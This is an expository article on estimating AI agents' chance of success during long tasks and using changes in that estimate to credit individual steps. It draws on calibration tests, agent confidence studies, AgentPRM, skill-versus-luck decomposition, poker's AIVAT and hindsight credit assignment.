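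Setlur and colleagues tested this by using the credits to guide a search for solutions with Google's Gemma 2 models. For the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, a prover (the model whose chance of success is estimated) worked better with four tries than with two or 32. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion one. They measured whether the credits improved the search, so the results don't show which prover would best match a human grader's marks.

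Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) later compared such scores with human labels in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They had seven models continue mathematical solutions from intermediate steps, and labelled a step correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 depending on the model, on an F1 scale where 1 is perfect. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters scored highest, while a general model with 32 billion scored 0.55. These labels can be wrong because a capable model can repair a wrong step and still reach the right answer, while a weak one can make mistakes after a correct step.

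Xie and colleagues treat the estimate's dependence on the model that continues the task as noise, because whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on that model. They had another model look for continuations that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step, and stopped counting those as successes. For a 7-billion-parameter general model, this raised the F1 score from 0.52 to 0.69. Setlur and colleagues instead want to reward steps that make a correct final answer more likely, and argue that a model may need some trivial or repetitive steps to get there. Anyone who grades by changes in the estimated chance of success has adopted this second aim, and should say which model's chance the credits describe.

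A trained estimator's continuation policy comes from the runs it was trained on. Yao and colleagues used an existing estimator, trained on other agents' coding runs, to choose one of eight attempts by the model Nemotron 3 Ultra. The chosen attempts passed 58 to 60 percent of the time, depending on how much of each run the estimator scored. Choosing at random would have given 59 percent.

### Checking the estimates without knowing the true values

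Nobody can observe the true V partway through a task, but a grader can check the estimates in two ways using the results of many finished attempts. The first is to test calibration by counting how many of the attempts rated near a given value went on to succeed.

To help resolve the dispute over the refactoring, a grader could collect many runs in which the original estimator gave about 0.75 after a refactoring and the alternative gave about 0.90, then see which figure was closer to the pass rate. The grader should check each stage of the task separately, because an estimator can be too low early and too high later, yet look right on average. Yao and colleagues' scores would fail at one or more stages, because the same set of runs can't have a pass rate of both 43 and 85 percent.

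The other check looks at how much the estimates move. It comes from the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2021. Square each change in V and add up the squares for the whole attempt. If the forecasts are correct, then over many attempts that run to a definite result

average of Σ (change in V)² = V₀(1 − V₀)

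where V₀ is the starting estimate. If the starting estimates vary, compare the average of the sums with the average of V₀(1 − V₀).

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 0.25. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to 0 and stays there, so the squared changes sum to 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, so they sum to 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average sum is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

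The proof takes V(1 − V) as a measure of uncertainty, which is largest at 0.5 and zero once the result is in. For a change from V to V′, a little algebra gives

(V′ − V)² − [V(1 − V) − V′(1 − V′)] = (2V − 1)(V − V′)

The left side is the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty. If the forecast is correct, V′ equals V on average, because a forecaster who expected the estimate to rise should already have raised it. The right side therefore averages zero, so the squared changes and the falls in uncertainty have the same average. Over a whole attempt, the falls add up to the initial uncertainty, V₀(1 − V₀).

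Both estimators in the coding example start with an uncertainty of 0.24, since 0.40 × 0.60 equals 0.60 × 0.40. The squared changes sum to 0.22 for the original and 0.06 for the alternative. If the submission had failed, the sums would have been 0.72 and 0.86. One run is very little evidence of whether an estimator is correct, because a correct forecaster's estimates can change only slightly in many successful runs and sharply in a few failed ones. Even 100 attempts may not be enough. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters gave each new piece of evidence 20 percent too much weight, and the test detected the error only 62 percent of the time with 100 sequences of forecasts.

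With more data, the test can detect small faults. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to FanGraphs' win probabilities for 11,753 baseball games from 2006 to 2010. The squared changes came to 93.1 percent of what the rule requires, so the estimates moved slightly too little. There are two possible reasons: FanGraphs used results from the previous ten years, during which the game may have changed, and its estimates ignored how the teams had reached the current situation. The estimates were still well calibrated, so estimates can pass a calibration check and fail this test. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closer to the rule, at 101.2 percent after the researchers removed very small trades.

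Random error increases the total. If the errors at successive boundaries are unrelated, they add 2s² per change on average. With s = 0.05, that is 0.005 per change and 0.305 over a 61-step run, which is more than 0.25, the largest possible value of V₀(1 − V₀). If the errors have correlation r, they add 2s²(1 − r) per change on average, which is the square of the credit's error SD from the earlier formula. So if random error is the only fault, the excess movement in the estimates measures how noisy the credits are.

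Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested whether language models change their beliefs too much in response to new data when choosing experiments. They used another model to estimate these beliefs from written reasoning, which introduced errors. When they added similar errors to the beliefs of a simulated agent that updated perfectly, the test wrongly showed it overreacting. An error that makes one change in belief look too large makes the next look too small, so they could estimate the noise from consecutive changes and subtract it. After this correction, the simulated agent no longer appeared to overreact, but all five language models still did.

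People tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, and these errors can cancel out in the average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) therefore tests whether the excess movement varies with the strength of the evidence. For agent tasks, a grader could run the test separately on early and late segments. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses a related test of whether the current estimate predicts the direction of the next change, which it shouldn't.

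An estimator can pass both checks and still be useless for grading. Suppose it gives every attempt at a task the agent's usual pass rate, say 0.40, and never changes that figure until the result arrives. It is calibrated, because 40 percent of the attempts succeed. Its squared changes average 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, as the rule requires. Yet every segment except the last gets zero credit. While the agent is still working, a useful estimator must also distinguish the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail.

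## Can an agent's success be forecast partway through a task?

A baseball analyst can look up V in a table, because any two games with the same inning, score, outs and runners on base count as the same position. Two records of a coding agent's work almost never match, so researchers have to estimate V instead, using four main sources.

| Source of V | What goes in | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained value model | The record so far, as text or as measurements | Many finished attempts with known results |
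| Stated confidence | The agent's own view of the task, plus a request for a number | Almost nothing, unless developers train it to be accurate |
| Model acting as judge | The transcript, the task's rules and the tool descriptions | A capable model, run again at every boundary |
| Earlier attempts | The record so far and other attempts at the same task | Repeated attempts, often with known results |

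Like the football models, a trained value model learns from many points in finished attempts, each labelled with the final result. *EarlyEval* (2026) turns the record into several hundred numbers and scores them with two collections of small decision trees, one to recognise successes and one to recognise failures. Scoring takes less than a millisecond, so it can run after every step, whereas using a language model as judge would add substantial computation each time. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) instead uses 48 measurements of the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the words it wrote. Its simple formula gave steady results with only 100 to 400 labelled attempts, but not every model provider reveals those probabilities.

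The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, but agents that haven't been trained to estimate this are usually far too optimistic. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77 percent chance of success but succeeded 22 percent of the time. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before they started. All of them were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points among the models it quotes. On the harder of two sets of tasks, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rate fell.

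In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) had each agent's own model estimate whether the agent's finished attempt had succeeded. They gave the model the transcript up to the agent's last action, along with the rules and tool descriptions. In most of their tests, this was the best of the methods that use little compute. The wording of the request also matters. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by asking the model to look for bugs.

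Bouchard and Chauhan also ran three more attempts at each task and measured how well they agreed with the first, for example in which tools the agent used. Agreement often predicted success better than the judge's verdict did, and it requires no known results. But attempts can agree because they all fail in the same way. No method was reliable for every model and set of tasks. A more direct method is to rerun the task many times from the point in question and count the successes.

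### Easy tasks and good attempts

Most studies of these estimators report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But an estimator can have a high AUROC even if it can't judge an attempt at all.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two real coding tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose an estimator gives every attempt at the first task a 0.9 chance of success and every attempt at the second a 0.1 chance, without reading any of them.

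There are 10 successes and 10 failures, which make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the estimator ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs both attempts are at the same task and their scores tie, so each pair counts as half. The estimator ranks the last pair in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although within either task it is 0.5.

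With hundreds of tasks, same-task pairs almost disappear. If w is their share of all pairs, then

overall AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for all other pairs)

In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, w was at most 0.00068. They trained a predictor on one of these datasets, which contains 80,036 coding attempts by three Llama 3 models, and tested its predictions after fixed numbers of turns.

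| What the predictor has seen | Overall AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Nothing but each model's failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

A second set contained 67,074 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B. The within-task figure stayed at about 0.50 for the first twenty turns, while the overall figure was about 0.66. A reader who saw only the overall figure would think the predictor had learned something about the attempts.

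An estimator that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones is little better for grading than one that never changes its estimate, because a segment's grade is the difference between two estimates and the task's initial difficulty affects both equally. It is also a poor basis for abandoning attempts early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that abandoning attempts became worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

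### Training an agent to state its own chances

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested whether training could make an agent's stated confidence a better forecast. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (an online shop). At every step it wrote an action, followed by a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Training rewarded each number according to the final result:

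reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated chance as a fraction, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The best strategy is to state the true chance. If that is 0.2, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while stating 0.5 earns 0.75 and stating 0 earns 0.80. Other methods reward confidence for matching the correctness of the current step, but Hathidara argues that many different actions may be right at any point in a long task.

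In the first experiment, the model learned from recorded attempts and did not act on its own choices. Hathidara compared its confidence with a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
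| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The simple predictor beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The WebShop result is also uncertain (interval 0.77 to 0.91) because the test data contained only about 20 successes.

Step number predicts failure because failed attempts tend to go on longer, a pattern that *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) also describes in coding agents. An attempt that reaches step 25, for example, will probably fail. An estimate based on step number can be accurate but useless for grading, because it falls a little with each step, so every segment loses credit just for using up time.

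Hathidara then removed the part of the confidence that step number and length could explain. The trained model's AUROC remained above chance, at 0.626 in ALFWorld, 0.677 in TextWorld and 0.811 in WebShop, while the untrained model's was close to chance, between 0.48 and 0.53. Training had therefore added some information, but the recordings held only one attempt per task, so it is impossible to tell from them whether that information was about the task or the particular attempt.

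A second experiment addressed this by letting the agent act in ALFWorld and learn from six attempts at each task. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards and tested them on new tasks. These are the results for the first three steps:

| Comparison | Untrained AUROC | Trained AUROC, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts together | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
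| Within a task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

The overall figure rose significantly in all four versions. The between-task figure also rose in all four, but only one of those gains was significant. The within-task AUROC did not detectably improve. It fell by 0.03 to 0.09, which was within the margin of error, on the 7 to 13 tasks where the trained and untrained agents each had at least one success and one failure.

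Training mainly helped the agent recognise hard tasks sooner. In a test with random sampling switched off, the untrained agent gave all 64 tasks a confidence of exactly 50 at the first step. After training, its first-step confidence ranked the tasks better than chance. The training method helps explain this, because when all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes the agent's confidence towards zero at every step of each one. This teaches the agent about the task but not about what separates a good attempt from a bad one.

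The results in TextWorld were more mixed. On the tasks that allowed a comparison, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three. Yet the trained agent averaged only 0.506 over those three steps, against 0.476 for the untrained agent. A control agent, whose training rewarded the format of its confidence but not its accuracy, scored 0.517. Hathidara therefore does not attribute the early gain to the calibration reward alone.

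In ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and observed success, known as the expected calibration error, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from lowering every forecast. Mean confidence dropped from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, in an environment where only 6 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Their formula had a calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for stated confidence, but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.644 compared with 0.614). Better calibration therefore makes V more believable on average, but does not necessarily make changes in V more informative.

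### Comparing an attempt with earlier ones

*Divergent Paths* introduces Precog-RM, a model that distinguishes successful from failed attempts at the same task, provided it has labelled examples. A text encoder turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of 3,072 numbers. A small neural network then condenses the whole attempt into 128 numbers. During training, the network learns to place successful attempts at a task near one another and away from the failures.

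For a new task, the method averages the positions of a few known successes, does the same for a few known failures, and measures how far the new attempt lies from each average. If d₁ is the distance to the successes and d₀ the distance to the failures, the estimated probability of success is

e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₀))

An attempt at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures gets 0.73.

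The researchers tested complete attempts by three models on Tau2-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (sequences of function calls) and AgentClinic (medical diagnosis). With about 33 labelled attempts at each task, the within-task AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. With four successes and four failures per task, it averaged 0.92 on Tau2-Bench, 0.88 on BFCLv3 and 0.78 on AgentClinic. Even with one success and one failure per task, it was 0.87, 0.84 and 0.71, respectively.

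Precog-RM needs examples of both success and failure on a task, so it can't score one that the agent has always passed or always failed. In Shen and colleagues' coding experiment, only 45 of the 150 tasks had at least one pass and one failure after eight attempts. The method therefore suits developers who train an agent repeatedly on the same tasks and collect plenty of examples, but it can't grade a single attempt at a user's bug report, where there are no earlier attempts to use as examples.

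The network also works on models whose attempts were not in its training data. Its AUROC averaged about 0.80 when it was trained on one model's attempts and tested on another's, and 0.84 when it was trained on two models' attempts. The AUROC was about 0.86 when the training data included the tested model. On new kinds of task, the network performed no better than the same network with random weights.

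Forecasts made during an attempt were less accurate. The researchers trained a version of the model on unfinished attempts and let it stop an attempt once it gave success or failure a probability above a chosen threshold. They report accuracy by threshold rather than by step. At a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45 percent of Tau2-Bench attempts and 37 percent of BFCLv3 attempts, which saved 20 and 16 percent of all steps. Its forecasts for the stopped attempts were right 84 and 90 percent of the time. At 0.8 it stopped more attempts, but its accuracy fell to 74 and 77 percent. Calibrated forecasts would have been right at least 80 percent of the time, so the model was overconfident. On AgentClinic its accuracy was near chance at every threshold.

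A grader would have to adjust these probabilities before subtracting them. Precog-RM trains on equal numbers of successes and failures, so a score of 0.5 means that the evidence favours neither outcome. If the agent normally passes the task 20 percent of the time, V should be 0.20 when the score is 0.5.

Success on AgentClinic is hard to forecast partly because an agent can reach both right and wrong diagnoses from the same interview. The researchers took finished interviews with simulated patients and had the agent redo only the final diagnosis, ten times for each interview. For the three models in the main experiments, all ten diagnoses were right or all ten were wrong in only 40 to 61 percent of interviews. Even an estimator that gave the exact chance of a correct diagnosis after each interview would have an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. A fourth model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was consistent in 95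 percent of interviews, which raised that limit to 0.99.

### Estimating promise and progress

Precog-RM learns to predict results, and any credit would be calculated afterwards by subtracting one prediction from another. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) includes this subtraction in the training itself. AgentPRM is a process reward model, a model trained to score intermediate steps as well as final answers. Xi, Liao and colleagues argue that an agent's steps often have no clear right or wrong. For example, a web agent trying to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which temporarily takes it away from its goal.

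AgentPRM estimates two quantities for each step. Promise, written Q, is the probability that the agent will eventually succeed after taking the action. Progress is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice at that point. If each action has a predictable effect and the only reward comes at the end, the value of that average choice equals the promise of the step before, so

progress = Q(this step) − Q(previous step)

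This is the same subtraction used to credit a baseball play. Training separately penalises errors in the promise and errors in the difference between neighbouring promises.

The model also needs target values to learn from. Rerunning the task from every step would supply them but is expensive, so Xi and colleagues combine the final result with the model's own current estimates. Suppose that in a successful attempt the estimates are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and then the result is 1. The changes are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40. The target for the second estimate starts at 0.40 and adds these changes, giving each one 0.95 times the weight of the one before:

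0.40 + 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.95² × 0.40 = 0.956

A weight of 0 would leave the estimate at 0.50, and a weight of 1 would make the target equal to the final result, so Xi and colleagues' weight of 0.95 puts the target close to the result. The target for the third estimate is 0.98, so the target for the progress between the two estimates is only 0.024, although the model's own estimates rose by 0.10. Targets that depend so heavily on the result are almost the same at neighbouring steps, so one attempt provides little information about which step made the difference.

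The method nevertheless worked well for choosing actions. In WebShop, an agent with a 3-billion-parameter model used a search that kept the eight best candidates at each stage. It succeeded 76 percent of the time with AgentPRM and 54.5 percent with a model that learned only step values from the results of whole attempts. Removing the progress term from AgentPRM's training lowered performance in every search method tested. These results show that the scores help an agent pick a better action, but the tests did not measure whether a step with a progress of 0.10 raised the chance of success by 0.10.

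### Tasks that last for hours

AgentPRM's environments allow at most 20 rounds of interaction, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on much longer tasks. Its 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each model attempted every task eight times. Agents could use the example cases provided to develop their work, but they were scored on hidden cases. The scores are continuous, so a forecast here is an expected score rather than a probability of success.

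After each attempt, the researchers asked the model to forecast its hidden score from the log. All 14 models guessed too high, by an average of 21 points out of 100. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80 percent of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55 percent of the time. Estimates the agents wrote while still working were 25 points too high.

Agents mainly had trouble predicting how their work would perform on new cases. They expected to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, but they scored about 18 points lower. In half the attempts, agents mentioned a risk that the work would not generalise, yet their forecasts in those attempts were just as far off as in the rest.

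Although the strongest models badly misjudge their scores, they can partly rank their own finished attempts at the same task. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast achieved 41 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice among the eight would have given, compared with 50 percent for picking by the score on the example cases. If forecasts were 21 points too high throughout a task, the error would distort only the last segment's credit, but forecasts made at the end can't show whether the excess was constant.

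Research agents, which search for and combine information from many sources, are also hard to forecast early. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five models with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The agents often switched from one direction of search to another, and their stated confidence became much more predictive only after the final switch. Partway through a task, there is no way to know whether the agent will switch again, so the final switch can be identified only from the finished record.

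### Why a good ranking can give bad credits

Suppose two estimators score the same two attempts at a task, one of which later succeeds. The figures are invented.

| Estimator and attempt | Start | After segment 1 | After segment 2 | After segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, successful attempt | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A, failed attempt | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B, successful attempt | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
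| B, failed attempt | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both estimators rank the successful attempt first after every segment, so both have a perfect within-task AUROC, and their final estimates are identical. But estimator A gives the first segment of the successful attempt +0.25 and the second +0.05, while estimator B gives them +0.02 and +0.33. The choice of estimator would therefore change which segment a grader thinks mattered more.

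AUROC doesn't measure the difference because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every estimate would leave AUROC unchanged but turn a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 into a rise from 0.04 to 0.09, halving the credit. AUROC measured on complete attempts, as in Precog-RM's best results, is even less informative because it ignores every estimate before the last. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a related warning from Raghu and others that AUROC doesn't measure whether a predicted probability means the same thing at different points in an attempt.

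None of the experiments above compares the change in V across a segment with a separate measurement of that change. Hathidara, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well the estimates rank attempts, Xi and colleagues tested whether the estimates lead to better actions, and Cole and colleagues compared forecasts with final scores.

A grader could partly test the changes in V against the results of finished attempts. It could collect all the segments in which V rose from about 0.50 to about 0.60 and check that about 60 percent of those attempts succeeded. About 60 percent should also have succeeded where V fell from about 0.70 to about 0.60. If 65 percent of that second group succeeded, and the estimates of 0.70 were right on average, then the estimator lowered V by 0.10 when it should have lowered it by 0.05. This checks the average change over many segments. To check the credit for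 a single segment, the grader would need separate estimates of V at its start and end, for instance from rerunning the task from each point.

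## Does a rise in the estimate show that the segment was done well?

If a grader knew the exact value of V at the start and end of every segment, each credit would be the true change in the agent's chance of success. The credits could still be a poor guide to how well the agent worked. In the coding example, the agent lost 0.10 for writing a test that exposed a real bug. V fell because of what the test revealed after the agent wrote it.

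### The choice and the news

Let Q stand for the estimated outcome once the agent has chosen an action but before anyone knows the result of that action. The credit then splits into two parts:

V(end) − V(start) = [Q − V(start)] + [V(end) − Q]

Q − V(start) is the credit for the choice. If the estimates are accurate, V(start) is the average of Q over all the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes each one, so this credit is positive when the agent chose better than it usually does in that position. V(end) − Q is the credit for the news, which is positive when the result was better than the action's average result.

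Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, call the two parts skill and luck. In their example, two people each buy a lottery ticket with their favourite numbers, and one of them wins. Both tickets had the same Q, so the difference between the two people is entirely luck. Pan and Schölkopf treat random events as the moves of an imaginary player called nature. For a task with a single reward at the end, their result is

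final result = V₀ + sum of skill + sum of luck

The luck averages zero for every action, because Q is the average of V(end) over the action's possible results. If an action has only one possible result, V(end) equals Q and there is no luck.

In the coding example, V was 0.55 after the agent had reproduced the reported bug. Suppose that half of all programs in this position contain a second bug. Suppose also that the agent writes a test half the time and otherwise goes straight to the repair. These invented figures give its chance of success in each case:

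| Action | No second bug | Second bug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | 0.75 | 0.45 | Q = 0.60 |
| Goes straight to the repair | 0.75 | 0.25 | Q = 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.75 | 0.35 | V = 0.55 |

Choosing to write the test scores 0.60 − 0.55 = +0.05. The test then exposes a bug, which lowers V to 0.45, so the result scores −0.15 and the total is −0.10. If the test had found no bugs, the choice would still have scored +0.05, but the result would have scored +0.15, for a total of +0.20.

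The test doesn't change the chance of success if the program has no second bug. If there is one, the test raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.45, because the agent can repair a bug it knows about.

Plain subtraction gives the agent negative credit for finding the bug because the earlier estimate was too high for a program that already contained it. Somebody who knew about the bug would have put V at 0.35 before the test and given the agent +0.10 for exposing it. For an agent that skipped the test, V would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.50, a loss of only 0.05. A grader who compared the two credits would rate the careless agent above the careful one. The careless agent would probably lose credit for the hidden bug later, in the segment where it submits.

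Plain subtraction gets this comparison right when averaged over many attempts. Writing the test scores +0.20 half the time and −0.10 half the time, an average of +0.05, while skipping it always scores −0.05. The error appears when a grader judges a single segment, or looks only at the segments in which an agent found a problem, where the estimate always fell.

The same test on the same code normally gives the same result, so an agent that could see every bug would never be surprised by a test. Pan and Schölkopf's 2024 analysis assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) extends the split to agents that know only the record so far. The news then includes any surprise in what the agent observes, even about something settled long before. News can also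 make an agent's work look better than it was. If an agent opens a file at random and finds the fault there, most of the rise in V is news, because nothing in the record had pointed to that file.

### Finding Q in an agent's record

The simplest way to get Q is to cut the record after the agent writes a command but before the output arrives, then apply the usual estimator. Kumar and colleagues already cut there, but the change in the estimate over their next segment reflects both the information in the output and the quality of the agent's summary.

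A segment with many actions needs a Q for each one. The segment's credit for choices is the sum of Q − V over its actions, and the rest of the change in the estimate is credit for news. Submitting was the only sensible thing left to do, so Q for the submission was 0.75, the same as V, and the whole +0.25 was credit for news.

AgentPRM's progress score subtracts the previous action's Q instead of the current state's V. When the results of actions are uncertain, the score for the current action therefore also reflects how the previous action turned out. If a search turned up something useful by chance, the agent's next action would score higher, whatever it was.

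Pan and Schölkopf used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, to test whether the luck term matters in training. In the games without random events, including the term made no difference. In the games with random events, agents trained with it scored higher than those trained without it. The probabilities of those events were unknown, so they had to train a second network to model what could happen next. The experiment measured game scores, so it does not show whether an expert watching the games would agree about which moves were skilful.

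### Subtracting the luck in poker

Poker researchers use a similar correction to compare players. In one match, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance because luck in the cards affects the score so much. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to remove much of that luck from the score.

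AIVAT starts with the chips a player won or lost. For each card dealt, a value function estimates what the hand would be worth after every card that could have come. AIVAT adds the average of those estimates to the score and subtracts the estimate for the card that did come, so a lucky card lowers the score and an unlucky one raises it.

Suppose the last card helps a player 25 percent of the time. The player wins 20 chips if it does and loses 4 if it doesn't. An accurate value function gives +20 and −4. An inaccurate one might give +10 and 0.

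| | Card helps | Card doesn't help | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | +20 | −4 | +2 |
| Correction, accurate values | −18 | +6 | 0 |
| Corrected score | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Correction, inaccurate values | −7.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Corrected score | +12.5 | −1.5 | +2 |

The correction averages zero with either value function, because it is the average of a quantity minus the quantity itself. The corrected score is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many hands its average matches the player's true average winnings. A better value function reduces the variation further but isn't needed to get the right average.

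AIVAT then applies the same correction to the decisions of any player whose strategy is known. Good poker players make some choices at random, including when to bluff, so a well-timed bluff can also be luck. Finally, AIVAT averages the result over all the private cards that the known player could have held while making the same public moves. The opponent couldn't see those cards, so they would have acted the same way whichever cards the player held.

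Burch and colleagues tested this on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a program played itself. The standard deviation fell by about two thirds, from 25.962 chips per hand to 8.095. An older method that corrected only for the cards reduced it to 21.293. The number of hands needed for a reliable comparison depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the new method needs about a tenth as many hands as using the uncorrected results.

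The size of the reduction depends on how accurate the value function is. In a much smaller poker game with nearly perfect values, AIVAT removed 99.8 percent of the standard deviation. When one player bet at random, which made the values fit the game less well, it removed 48 to 75 percent.

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, reports the use of AIVAT in a match between the program DeepStack and 33 professionals. Over 44,852 games, DeepStack won an average of 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of poker's two compulsory opening bets) per game. With AIVAT, the figure was 486 ± 40. AIVAT hardly changed the average, but it reduced the margin of error enough to show that DeepStack had beaten ten of the eleven players who finished their 3,000 games.

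### Why one segment gets less protection

This guarantee covers a player's average score. In the table, the hand was worth +2 before the last card, but the inaccurate value function scored it at +12.5 or −1.5. Those errors cancel over many hands, but a grader marking a single hand would see only one of them.

The division of credit between segments has no such guarantee. Suppose the estimator gave 0.85 instead of 0.75 when the coding agent's test found no bug. Q would rise to 0.65, and the credit for choosing to write the test would double from +0.05 to +0.10. The credit would be too high every time an agent wrote such a test, so averaging over more attempts would not remove the error.

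AIVAT also requires the probability of each chance event and the strategy of at least one player. In poker, the probabilities are known from the deck, and a program's developers can supply its strategy. For an AI agent, developers may have the probabilities with which the model chose its words, but nobody knows everything a website, a user or a test could return, or how likely each result is. If a grader assumes that half of the programs contain a second bug when only 30 percent do, the correction averages −0.06 instead of zero, so each such test lowers the agent's corrected score by 0.06 on average. The method would work better in a simulated environment where the developers set how often a tool fails or which customer turns up.

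### Work that pays off later

Removing the news doesn't help if the estimate rises only some time after the good work is done. Suppose that in the first segment the agent also writes a note about an unusual setting, and the estimator gives the note no value. Three segments later the agent reads the note and finds a fault it would otherwise have missed. V rises by 0.30, and the later segment gets all the credit. A better estimator would have raised V when the agent wrote the note.

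In a small task from *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019), the agent makes one choice at the start, then passes through several steps that look the same whatever it chose, and receives +1 or −1 at the end. A standard method that scores the first choice by its own estimates a few steps later can't learn the task, because those steps get the same estimate after a good choice as after a bad one. Waiting for the final result solves this, but the result then includes any random rewards the agent picked up on the way.

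Their alternative works backwards from the outcome. It compares how often the agent takes an action overall with how often it had taken that action in the attempts that reached a particular outcome:

hindsight ratio = P(action, given the outcome) / P(action)

A ratio of 1 means the action was irrelevant to the outcome, and a higher ratio means it helped. A version that used the final state as the outcome performed best with random rewards in the task above.

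By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the chance of the outcome given the action, divided by its chance overall. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the outcome is success, this is Q / V(start). The coding agent writes the test in 50 percent of all attempts from that position and in 54.5 percent of the successful ones, so the ratio is 1.09, the same as 0.60 / 0.55. Exact hindsight credit therefore compares the same two values as Q − V(start), but by division, and a bad test result doesn't change it. It helps with delayed effects because a method can learn the ratio directly from finished attempts, even if V doesn't change until much later.

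Zhu and colleagues simplify further by assuming that each action has one predictable effect. The ratio becomes V(end) / V(start), and its logarithm is a credit that adds up over a run, like the original credits. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 then counts as much as a rise from 0.40 to 0.80. But the assumption brings back the original problem when the agent doesn't know what it will find. The test that exposed a bug gets a ratio of 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, which is a penalty because it is below 1.

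### Hindsight with language models

A language model can word an action in so many ways that researchers can't count how often it takes each one. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model rescore its own actions. The method, HCAPO, shows the model the position before each action and the successful outcome, then measures the probability the model now gives to the words the agent wrote. It divides this score by the run's average, and actions that score above average get a larger share of the final reward. In successful runs, HCAPO cancels any negative adjustment, so that a doubtful hindsight score can't count against a step that may have helped.

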